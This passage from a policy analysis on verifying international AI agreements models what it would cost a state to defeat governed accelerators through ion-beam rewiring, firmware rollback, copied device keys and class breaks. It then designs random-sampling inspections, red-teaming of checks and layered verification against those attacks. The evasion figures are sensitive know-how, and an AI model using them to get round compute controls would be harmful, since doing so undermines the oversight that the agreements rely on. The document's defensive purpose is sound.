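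Aarne (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, proposed combining such cameras and access records with attestation from the chips. Together, they can expose a lie that no single record would reveal. Suppose an accelerator stops responding for two hours, its rack seal looks intact and the repair log is empty. The cause may be an ordinary crash, but if the door log shows that two technicians entered the room during that time, inspectors know which seal to send to a laboratory and which footage to request.

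All of this works only if inspectors can return. In January 2026 the IAEA told Iran that without declarations, reports and access to the affected sites, it could not conclude that no declared nuclear material had been diverted (IAEA 2026). In the open variant of the running example, the state would likewise shut the inspectors out, and the seals could not show them what happened next or stop the accelerators from running.

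## Estimating the cost and time to break

Once inspectors leave, the state can use as many of its 100,000 accelerators as it can break. How many it can break depends on money, laboratory time and how much of the work on one chip carries over to the next.

### A model of cost and time

The cost of altering N chips is

C = D + cN,

where D is the one-off cost of developing the attack and c is the cost of applying it to one chip. The time is

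T = T₀ + hN / (wH),

where T₀ is the development time, h is the laboratory hours per chip, w is the number of workstations and H is the hours each one runs in a year.

Suppose developing the attack costs $20 million, breaking each chip then costs $5,000 and takes eight laboratory hours, and the state has five workstations that each run 6,000 hours a year. These inputs are invented.

| Chips altered | Total cost | Cost per chip | Time after development |
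|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $20 million | $2 million | 1 day |
| 1,000 | $25 million | $25,000 | 3 months |
| 10,000 | $70 million | $7,000 | 2.7 years |
| 100,000 | $520 million | $5,200 | Almost 27 years |
| 100,000, by a class break with no cost per chip | $20 million | $200 | None |

When an attacker needs only a few chips, the total cost is a better guide than the cost per chip. Some agreements might cap how many chips an owner can connect. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* points out that a few compromised devices could pass training updates between supposedly separate clusters. Breaking ten chips at $2 million each would be very expensive per chip, but a state could easily afford the $20 million total to get around the cap.

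Development time may not delay the state at all, because the state can develop the attack on a few chips while the agreement is still in force and start altering the rest on the day it expels the inspectors.

### Attack-potential scores

Laboratories that certify smart cards already score how hard each attack is. *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), from the EU cybersecurity agency ENISA, assigns points for devising an attack and for repeating it on another device, then adds the two. If the easiest successful attack scores 31 or more, the device gets the top rating, resistance to attackers with "high" potential.

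The invented attack might score as follows:

| Factor | Assumption | Devising | Repeating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | More than a month, then eight hours per chip | 5 | 3 |
| Expertise | Ion-beam experts | 5 | 4 |
| Inside knowledge | Documents shared under a confidentiality agreement | 2 | 0 |
| Samples | 10 to 29 practice chips | 1 | 0 |
| Equipment | Ion-beam workstation costing over €200,000 | 5 | 6 |
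| Total | | 18 | 13 |

The total is 31 points, so a chip would earn the top rating if this were its easiest attack. The state would still get 1,000 altered chips for $25 million. For comparison, an older presentation from Common Criteria, the international certification scheme that ENISA's rules build on, gave 23 points to probing a card with no countermeasures.

The scores are of little use for judging how well a chip resists a state, because they stop rising at levels of effort a state can easily exceed. An attack that takes more than four months to repeat gets the same score for time, however much longer it takes. ENISA also treats an attack on a mass-produced chip as impractical if devising it takes 2,000 samples. The state in the running example could use up 2,000 accelerators and still have 98% of its fleet.

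ENISA expects testing a new chip to take about three person-months, whereas 1,000 attackers working for a year would put in 12,000 person-months. A short test can miss a flaw that a longer one would find. The EUCLEAK vulnerability went unnoticed through about 80 evaluations.

The scores account for class breaks. If devising the attack reveals a master key shared by every device, ENISA gives no points for repeating the attack. The invented attack would then score 18, and the chip's rating would fall from "high" to "basic".

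A related scheme, ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025), adds a factor for the attacker's "window of opportunity". A governed chip's owner always has the device, so a buyer should check that the score does not assume limited access.

### Laboratory prices

*The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (2025) proposes a chip that would make AI models harder to copy. It estimates that the equipment for physical reverse engineering costs $500,000 to $2 million to buy, or $5,000 to $10,000 a day to rent. The invented figure of $5,000 for eight hours is at the bottom of the rental range. At the $100 an hour that Anderson gave for an ion-beam workstation, eight hours would cost only $800, not counting any preparation.

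Rental prices can mislead because a state with a chip industry already owns these machines. It is limited by how many machines and operators it can take away from its factories. Equipment is also becoming easier to get. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* reports that electron microscopes and ion beams are getting cheaper. *Tamper Resistance* notes that "clever outsiders", the weakest of three attacker classes that IBM defined in 1991, now rent equipment once associated with the strongest.

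An estimate can also be too high because it prices a difficult attack when an easier one exists. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* estimates that extracting a model from its chip would cost at least $50,000, but says that power analysis might lower this cost.

### Bounties, published attacks and expert judgement

Companies pay bounties to people who report security flaws, and governments and brokers buy flaws to exploit. Pesoli and Errico (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, use both kinds of price to study the economics of finding software flaws. But these prices show what buyers will pay, which may be far from what the work costs. For example, Raspberry Pi offered $20,000 for breaking the RP2350, and a later laser attack on the chip used equipment worth about $250,000. People who already have a laboratory may attempt such a challenge for the publicity. A price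 for phone flaws is also weak evidence about accelerator firmware, which fewer outsiders have studied. A state can also order its own engineers to look for flaws without offering a bounty.

Published attacks give actual hours and equipment, but mostly for attacks that worked, and often on older or simpler chips. They can make an attack look too easy because they leave out failed attempts, or too expensive because the first team used costlier instruments than necessary, as happened with memory interposers before TEE.fail. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* cites a graduate student who used a laptop to break a highly certified Intel security module.

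Without measurements, estimates rely on expert judgement, and the experts disagree. Ansari expects physical attacks on thousands of chips to be too expensive. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* predicts that on-chip mechanisms will have irreparable flaws unless designers make a major effort, possibly including replacing millions of chips. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) found only limited evidence that tamper-proofing works in practice. A buyer who consults experts should ask for a separate range for each input, because two experts who disagree about whether an attack is feasible may only be assuming different numbers of workstations.

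### Whether invasive attacks scale

We can use the invented inputs to test Ansari's claim that ion-beam editing and probing "do not scale". Altering 5,000 chips would cost $45 million, or $9,000 each, and take 16 months on five workstations. That is well within the means of the state in the running example.

The claim looks stronger for the whole fleet. Five workstations would process only 15,000 chips in four years, which is about as long as an accelerator stays useful for the most advanced work.

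But the state can buy more workstations. It would need 134 to alter all 100,000 chips in a year. At $2 million each, they would cost $268 million and bring the total to $788 million, still less than the state's $1 billion. The state would also need about 440 full-time operators. ENISA notes that using such tools efficiently takes very long experience, and that only a small number of experts operate the most specialised ones. A shortage of operators could therefore delay the state more than a shortage of money, and employing hundreds of operators would be hard to keep secret.

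So far, these figures assume that every attempt succeeds. If a share p of attempts works and each failure destroys an accelerator worth A, the cost per usable chip, excluding development, is

(c + (1 − p)A) / p.

For an accelerator worth $30,000, this gives:

| Attempts that succeed | Cost per usable chip | Laboratory hours per usable chip |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $5,000 | 8 |
| 80% | $13,750 | 10 |
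| 50% | $40,000 | 16 |
| 20% | $145,000 | 40 |

At a 20% success rate, 1,000 usable chips would cost $165 million including development. The state could afford this, but it could not convert the whole fleet, because it would run out of chips after 20,000 successes.

The chip's design matters even more. If Petrie's off-switch worked as intended and each of its 10,000 blocks took an hour to bypass, five workstations would need more than 300 years to break 1,000 chips. Ansari's claim would hold for that chip, but not for one whose licence check depends on a single wire.

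A designer who wants to protect a large fleet should therefore focus on increasing the work that the attacker has to repeat. Doubling the development cost would add only $200 per chip across 100,000 chips, whereas doubling the laboratory hours would add almost 27 years on five workstations or force the state to find twice as many machines and operators.

### Class breaks

An attack that works on every chip avoids most of these limits. *Tamper Resistance* gives two examples from ordinary products. Reverse-engineering remote car keys led to class breaks that noticeably increased car theft, and reverse-engineering the Mifare contactless card compromised many building locks and transport ticketing systems.

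The larger the fleet, the more it pays to look for a class break first. Suppose a search costs $20 million and the state must still pay for the physical attack if the search fails. For 100,000 chips, a successful search saves $520 million, so the search is worthwhile if its chance of success exceeds about 4%. For 1,000 chips, it saves only $25 million, so the chance would have to exceed 80%. The state might accept worse odds to save time.

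The same reasoning supports Ansari's greater concern about production backdoors, because the factory repeats the attacker's work on every chip.

Class breaks can also cost the defender far more than the attacker. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* calculates that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. At the same price, replacing the 100,000 accelerators in the running example would cost $3 billion, 150 times the cost of the class break.

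A maker could reduce the damage by varying the design. If the fleet contained ten versions of the security circuits and each needed a separate $20 million attack, breaking them all would cost $2,000 per chip instead of $200. But the maker would have to design, test and maintain ten versions, and they would have to differ enough that one flaw did not affect them all.

### Comparing the attack with other sources of computing power

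Altering chips makes little sense for a state that can get unrestricted ones more cheaply. The $30,000 price for an H100 dates from 2023, and Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* gives a price of $40,000. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutions had obtained at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. That is about $30,000 each, though the chips may include several models.

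At a market price P, altering chips becomes cheaper than buying new ones when N exceeds

D / (P − c) = $20 million / ($30,000 − $5,000) = 800 chips.

At $40,000 the threshold is about 570 accelerators, so a state that needs only a few hundred unrestricted ones would do better to smuggle them, as long as the smuggled chips aren't governed too. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* warns that the stock of chips without such mechanisms keeps growing while designers develop the mechanisms.

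Smuggling on a larger scale is harder to measure. C4ADS identified 50 shipments of restricted chips, worth about $13.4 million, that reached Hong Kong and China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. At $30,000 per chip, that would be roughly 450 chips. C4ADS thinks the true volume is almost certainly higher. A state that could smuggle tens of thousands of chips might not need to attack governed ones.

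A state could also rent computing power abroad, combine many slower chips or make its own accelerators. Comparisons between these options should count computing work rather than chips. If a domestic accelerator did a third as much work as a governed one, the state would need three to replace each governed chip, plus the electricity and network equipment to run them. If the state had no other source of computing power, a governed chip could be worth much more to it than the market price.

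### AI and the labour of finding flaws

Searching firmware for flaws takes a lot of skilled labour, and AI systems can now do much of it. A second review called *SoK*, on AI in software security (November 2026), found that by October 2025 AI agents could discover, confirm and patch real flaws without human help. Within months, open-weight models, which anyone can download, could also discover and confirm them. A state can run such models on its own computers without an AI company noticing or refusing.

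*SoK* also cites a report from April 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, almost always without human intervention. Anthropic restricted access to selected partners and launched a project to use the model to secure critical software. But Schneier on Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) reported that by May the UK's AI Security Institute had found a generally available model to be comparable to Mythos.

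There is also evidence that AI can find flaws in firmware. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026) describes using AI agents to look for them in firmware, operating-system kernels and Windows drivers. The agents worked best when they followed a structured series of steps, and better reverse-engineering tools helped them, so skilled people still had work to do. A blog post by the chip-technology company Arteris, *AI-Accelerated Software Security Vulnerability Discovery*, states that Mythos found chains of firmware flaws that gave full control of smartphones.

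No one appears to have measured how much labour AI saves on accelerator firmware. Security researcher Nicholas Carlini said at Anthropic's launch briefing that he had found more bugs in a couple of weeks than in the rest of his life, according to VentureBeat. His remark suggests a large saving, but he made it at a product launch and was talking about software in general.

AI has also helped defeat a protection built into a chip. Apple spent five years developing Memory Integrity Enforcement, which uses features of its processors to block attacks that corrupt memory. According to Cult of Mac's *The iPhone and Mac security Apple spent 5 years building?*, Calif, a small security company, used the AI model Claude Mythos to find bugs and built a working attack on Apple's M5 chip in five days. Expert Insights' *Claude Mythos Helped Researchers Exploit Apple’s Flagship Security Feature* added that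 Mythos found the bugs quickly because they belonged to known types, and that getting past the protection still took human expertise. The attack was software, so it does not show that AI makes it easier to open or probe a chip.

Chip makers can use the same tools to find flaws before a state does. Pesoli and Errico expect AI to make possible flaws easier to find, so that the main shortage becomes people to review and release fixes. Because fixes may never reach a governed chip after it is sold, its maker would benefit most from using AI before manufacture.

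Physical attacks still need a laboratory. *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs* (2026) describes attackers reading chips with ion beams and optical probes, and an AI system can't replace either. Machine learning does help interpret the results. Krachenfels and colleagues used neural networks to read key bits from laser images, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* notes that learning-based methods have defeated established defences against side channels. However, no published study seems to show an AI agent carrying out a physical attack on a chip or reducing the laboratory hours each chip takes.

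In the model, AI would therefore mainly reduce D, the development cost. If it cut D from $20 million to $2 million, altering 1,000 chips would cost $7,000 each instead of $25,000, and a class break across 100,000 chips would cost $20 each. Physically altering all 100,000 would still cost about $5,000 each and take five workstations almost 27 years.

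## Combining chip safeguards with inspections

Altering 1,000 accelerators might cost the state in the running example $25 million and take three months of laboratory work. That money and work are wasted if inspectors recognise one of the altered chips in time. Inspectors can't examine 100,000 accelerators every few weeks, but a random sample will probably include at least one altered chip.

### How many chips to check

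Suppose a fleet has N chips, M of them altered, and inspectors check n at random. Any one altered chip stays out of the sample with probability 1 − n/N, so the chance b of missing all of them is about

b = (1 − n/N)^M.

Solving for n gives

n = N(1 − b^(1/M)).

This assumes that the check always recognises an altered chip. If it does so only with probability q, each altered chip escapes with probability 1 − qn/N, and the sample must grow to

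n = N(1 − b^(1/M)) / q.

The table gives the sample needed for a 5% chance of missing every altered chip in a fleet of 100,000.

| Altered chips | q = 1 | q = 0.5 | q = 0.1 | q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 299 | 598 | 2,990 | 29,900 |
| 100 | 2,950 | 5,900 | 29,500 | Impossible |
| 10 | 25,900 | 51,800 | Impossible | Impossible |
| 1 | 95,000 | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible |

"Impossible" means the chance of a miss would exceed 5% even if inspectors checked every chip. The last row confirms that inspectors can't be relied on to catch a theft that requires only one altered chip.

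For a 5% miss probability, the formula gives a sample of about 3N/(qM) chips, which explains why two proposals seem to disagree. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes chips that record fingerprints of the models they train, so that one inspected chip can expose a forbidden training run. It found that inspectors must sample a roughly fixed fraction of the owner's fleet. Cankaya writes that the effort does not grow with the amount of computing monitored. The first result holds if a violation requires a fixed number of chips, and the second if it requires a fixed share of the fleet. In the running example, a violation requires a fixed 1,000 chips, so a fleet of a million would need a sample of about 2,990.

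A detection chance below 95% might still deter the state. Cankaya borrows a rule from cryptography that a state has no incentive to cheat if the chance of detection times the penalty for being caught exceeds the expected gain. If the penalty were ten times the gain, a detection chance just above 10% would be enough, and 11 random checks provide that. But other governments want to be confident that they would detect cheating, however the state weighs the risk, so 95% is a more sensible target.

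### Why the check is the weak point

The registry of chips gives N, and the parties choose M and b when they write the requirement. They can only estimate q, the chance that a check finds a flaw if there is one, and the state will try to lower it. Cankaya's sampling table assumes that q = 1, in which case 300 checks have a 95% chance of exposing a violation affecting 1% of chips. At q = 0.1, the chance falls to 26%.

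The value of q depends on what the state has done. No one appears to have published measurements for accelerators, so the values in the last column are judgements.

| What the state did | Check that leaves the chip working | Likely q |
|---|---|---|
| Moved the accelerator and left a broken one | Run a calculation that needs a working accelerator | High |
| Left an interposer or glitching implant in the server | Open the server and compare it with photographs | High |
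| Used such a device and then removed it | The same, plus seals | Low |
| Installed old or altered firmware | Ask the chip for a signed report | High, unless the state has the device key |
| Rewired the licence check | Withhold the licence and see whether the chip still runs | High, unless the state can switch the bypass off |
| Copied the device key | None | Close to zero |

An average q can be misleading, because the formula assumes that each check succeeds or fails independently. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the state has found an alteration the check can't detect. Inspectors will then miss the violation at least 20% of the time, even if they check all 100,000 chips.

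An inspecting body can measure q by red-teaming, which means having a separate team play the attacker:

1. The red team alters some accelerators by every method it thinks the state might use.
2. It mixes them with a larger number of untouched ones in ordinary servers.
3. Inspectors examine them with their usual tools and time limits, without knowing how many are altered.
4. The red team counts the altered chips they found and the sound chips they wrongly flagged, separately for each method.

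If inspectors found 12 of 20 altered chips, the best estimate of q would be 0.6. But with so few chips, the inspecting body could be 95% confident only that q was above about 0.39, so it should plan for about 770 checks instead of 500. It should also use the result for the tampering method that inspectors found hardest to detect, because the state will choose that one.

Even a careful test probably overstates q, since few red teams will have $1 billion. Cankaya also notes that an attacker can rehearse in secret on replicas and use only the attacks that work reliably. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests publishing some details of the checks so that outsiders can test them, and keeping others confidential. Keeping details confidential makes it harder for the state to rehearse its attacks.

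### An inspection plan for 100,000 accelerators

Aarne and Petrie list three ways to compromise governed devices: rigging their manufacture, diverting them to a secret data centre, and tampering with them in place. The plan below deals mainly with tampering in place and diversion from declared sites. It assumes ten data centres with 10,000 accelerators each.

1. **Visits.** Once in every 25-day period, inspectors arrive at all ten sites on the same randomly chosen day, with a few hours' notice.
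2. **Selection.** They draw servers at random from the registry after they arrive. Each side contributes a secret random number to the draw, so neither can steer it.
3. **Custody.** They seal the chosen servers at once and keep them in view of a camera until a team can examine them.
4. **Non-destructive checks.** They open each server, compare it with earlier photographs, and connect their own equipment to test the accelerators' keys, firmware, licence checks and performance.
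5. **Destructive checks.** They send suspicious chips and ten others chosen at random to a laboratory.
6. **Replacements.** New and failed chips stay in sealed crates, as in the repair procedure described earlier. Both sides record the serial numbers, and inspectors check every replacement at the next visit.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) recommended short-notice visits at random times, in which inspectors would name chips by their unique identifiers and the operator would provide access to those chips. It also suggested video surveillance of data centres, storage and transport.

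#### Meeting the 90-day limit

Visits every 90 days would be too slow. If the state altered its thousandth chip the day after a visit, inspectors would return about 90 days later and need another 15 days for laboratory work, so they would have results about 105 days after the alteration.

Subtracting those 15 days from the limit leaves 75. Any stretch of 75 days contains at least two complete 25-day periods, and therefore at least two visits. If each visit has a 22% chance of missing every altered chip, the chance that two visits both miss them all is 0.22 × 0.22, or about 5%. At q = 1, inspectors must check 150 accelerators per visit to achieve this, or 15 at each site.

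Inspectors have to visit every site. If they visited only one at random each time, the state could keep all its altered chips in one data centre, and two visits would have only a 19% chance of reaching it.

Longer notice also gives the state more time to hide altered chips. If it hid half of them during a delay at the gate, inspectors would have to check twice as many chips to have the same chance of finding an altered one.

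#### The workload when checks are unreliable

At q = 0.1, inspectors need to check about 1,500 accelerators per visit. Opening a server is most of the work, so they should check all eight accelerators inside.

Suppose the state has altered all eight accelerators in each of 125 servers. If checking a chip has an independent 10% chance of detecting the alteration, inspectors who check all eight will detect an altered server 57% of the time (1 − 0.9^8 = 0.57). They then need to check about 260 servers per visit. At two hours per server, one team at each site would finish in six or seven working days. But if all eight chips have the same alteration and the check detects either all of them or none, checking the other seven adds nothing. Inspectors would then need to check nearly 1,500 servers per visit, and each site would need at least two teams to finish before the next visit.

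False alarms add to the work. Checking 260 servers means checking about 2,080 accelerators. If the checks wrongly flagged 0.5% of sound chips, inspectors would send about ten sound chips to the laboratory after each visit.

#### How many chips to take apart

If inspectors check ten random chips per visit, each visit has only a 10% chance of including one of the 1,000 altered chips. Random checks are more useful against a change to a whole production run, because a single chip could reveal it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes such a check at the factory, where inspectors would compare a few randomly chosen chips with the intended design.

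If red-teaming showed that non-destructive checks could not detect a rewired chip, the inspecting body could take all 150 apart at each visit, and governments could afford this. It would use up about 2,200 accelerators a year, which at $30,000 each would cost $66 million, or about 2% of the fleet's value. At the speed of Puschner and colleagues' 28 nm trial, imaging a security area of one million cells takes about 25 hours, so ten microscopes could process 150 chips in 15 days, though imaging a leading-edge accelerator would probably take longer.

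Taking a chip apart won't show whether somebody has copied its key. If the chips stay in place but report falsely, inspectors need evidence from other sources.

### Two layered schemes

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker and colleagues, describes six "largely independent" layers of verification. A fully developed layer could in principle verify compliance on its own.

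| Layer | How it could expose a violation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Chips sign records of the work they do | The state may defeat the chips |
| Network taps | Traffic between chips does not match the declared work | The most thorough taps require redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other analogue sensors | Chips use more power than the declared work needs | Small violations disappear in the measurement error |
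| Whistleblower programmes | An employee reports the violation | A small, loyal team may keep the secret |
| Interviews | Employees contradict one another | Employees may lie well |
| National intelligence | Spies or intercepted messages reveal it | Other countries can't easily check the evidence |

The inspection plan above supports several of these layers. For example, inspectors can check during visits whether somebody has tampered with a chip's secure boot or with a power meter.

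The paper also breaks compliance into four claims: the chips did the work the state declared, the declared work follows the rules, the declared chips did no other work, and there are no undeclared chips. To cheat, the state needs only one false claim to go undetected. If inspectors had a 95% chance of exposing a lie about any of the first three claims but only a 20% chance of exposing hidden chips, the state would hide chips. It could also combine violations, such as by altering 500 declared accelerators and hiding another 500.

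Baker and colleagues based their analysis on published work and 18 expert interviews, not on trials. They expect the three technical layers to remain open to circumvention until research advances substantially. Ansari similarly finds that the hardware mechanisms most needed for treaties are the least mature.

The three layers that rely on people could start sooner, but their value depends on how many people know about the violation. Suppose each person who knows has a 1% chance of reporting it within a year. If 300 people know, the chance that at least one reports it is 95%, compared with 18% if 20 people know. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to its GPT-4 model, so secretly developing a comparable model might involve hundreds of people, while altering 1,000 chips on five workstations could take far fewer.

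Cankaya's system, which he is developing at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), assumes the accelerators are untrustworthy. It uses seals, PUFs and hardware signing keys, but never as the only defence against counterfeits and tampering. Guards, cameras and inspections protect network taps, which, like the gateway described earlier, record fingerprints of the traffic. Inspectors later pick fingerprints at random, and the state must supply the matching data to the three groups of computers mentioned earlier. These computers repeat the calculation in an isolated room.

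Inspectors could expose an accelerator that reports falsely with a copied key, because the recorded data would not match the declared work. The state can't safely delete the records either, since missing data counts as a failed check. Inspectors can also recheck old records with better software, so the state has to defeat future checks as well as current ones.

Cankaya aims for a system that costs less than 10% of the price of the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%, and that can be ready in weeks or months using existing components. Like the gateway, the taps miss accelerators that the state has moved elsewhere, so someone still has to count the chips.

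### When layers share a weakness

If three layers each miss 20% of violations and their failures are independent, a violation gets past all three only 0.2³ = 0.8% of the time. If 5 of those 20 percentage points come from a weakness that defeats every layer at once, a violation gets past all three at least 5% of the time, so combining the layers helps much less.

| Number of layers | Chance that all miss, if independent | Chance that all miss, with the shared weakness |
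|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 7.4% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 5.4% |
| 6 | 0.006% | 5.0% |

With a shared weakness, going from three layers to six achieves almost nothing. Finding and removing the weakness would reduce the risk far more.

The running example could have several such weaknesses:

- If the registry omits 1,000 accelerators from the start, inspectors will never draw them.
- An insider at the inspecting body could reveal the dates of visits and the methods used in confidential checks.
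- The cameras, electronic seals and network taps might all use the same microcontroller, so one flaw could defeat them all.
- A power cut could stop every sensor in the building.

Cankaya makes the same point about the computers in his isolated room. They can securely check one another only if they don't have the same vulnerabilities, so he wants independently sourced components and little shared code. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival blocs each make a security processor for the same device. The device would lock if the two processors disagreed. The blocs could also build separate enclosures, one inside the other. Aarne and Petrie think the idea would still be viable if the cost of security rose from, say, 5% to 10% of the chip's price.

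Layers can also strengthen one another. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that a state needs people to find flaws in chips, tamper with them or swap their designs. Each technical layer the state must defeat may therefore add people who could reveal the violation. The effect is strongest if each attack requires a different team.

### Objections to relying on inspections

#### The state can refuse access

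A state can block an inspection by refusing to let inspectors in. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* says the other parties could presume that a refusal indicates a violation, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation, or define refusal itself as a violation. The agreement should also set a deadline, in hours, for admitting inspectors, because a state could cause long delays without ever formally refusing.

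A right to inspect may achieve little if nobody uses it. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members demand "challenge inspections", but none had taken place by 2021. Routine inspections are probably safer to rely on, because they can begin without anyone accusing the state of anything. Neither kind of inspection helps in the open variant of the running example.

#### The chips may be somewhere else

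Random checks in declared data centres cannot detect a secret one. The usual proposal is to track chips from the factory to their destruction and to search for hidden sites using satellites, suppliers' records and intelligence. Ansari mentions infrared imaging, which can detect a data centre's heat.

These methods are better at finding large sites. A thousand accelerators at 1,200 watts each use 1.2 megawatts, not counting other equipment. Many ordinary factories use at least that much. The methods in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* are meant to detect the use of thousands of chips over several months, so the running example is at or below their detection limit.

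Inspections can still find accelerators that have gone missing from declared sites. A state with its own chip industry can also make chips that never enter the registry, and these are harder to find. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes inspectors, cameras, staff interviews and inventory audits at chip factories, and rates this as highly feasible within a year. The audits would have to be precise, because one silicon wafer holds about 60 large accelerator dies, so fewer than 20 wafers could yield 1,000. The factory could report working dies as defective, so inspectors must also count the scrap and watch its destruction.

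#### Inspectors may be spies

To guard against spying and sabotage, the state's own staff can accompany the inspectors everywhere, as hosts have done for decades in nuclear arms control. They can also shut down each server chosen for inspection and remove its storage drives before anyone opens it. Inspections would also reveal where the chips are, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other the locations of their nuclear bases despite the risk of attack.

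The state may still insist on closing its most sensitive rooms to inspectors, which would leave the chips in them unchecked. If 2% of the fleet were exempt, the state could alter 2,000 chips, twice the 1,000 that count as a serious violation. The inspecting body should therefore agree to exemptions only if they cover well under 1,000 chips, or if it can monitor the closed rooms from outside.

#### Detection may come too late

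Repeated sampling limits what a state can gain by starting slowly, because every visit is another chance to find an altered chip. Suppose the state alters ten chips a week and inspectors visit every 25 days, checking 150 chips each time at q = 1. They have a better than even chance of finding an altered chip by the fifth visit, and about a 95% chance by the tenth, on day 250. By then the state would have altered about 360 chips and gained about 45,000 chip-days, half of what 1,000 accelerators provide in 90 days.

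More frequent checks would reduce this further. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* estimates that detecting violations several times faster raises the cost roughly in proportion, and notes that extra speed has limited value once political deliberation takes longer than the checks.

A suspicious chip may also lead to a dispute over whether the state cheated. Cankaya warns that a state could blame every anomaly on a malfunction, but that treating every malfunction as cheating would soon wreck the agreement. Baker and colleagues suggest first asking for an explanation, then investigating the suspicious site more closely, then using more intrusive methods, and in extreme cases demanding that the state switch off some or all of its clusters until the matter is settled.

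The chips' own safeguards can back up that last demand. With weekly licences, withholding renewals would stop the 99,000 unaltered chips within seven days.
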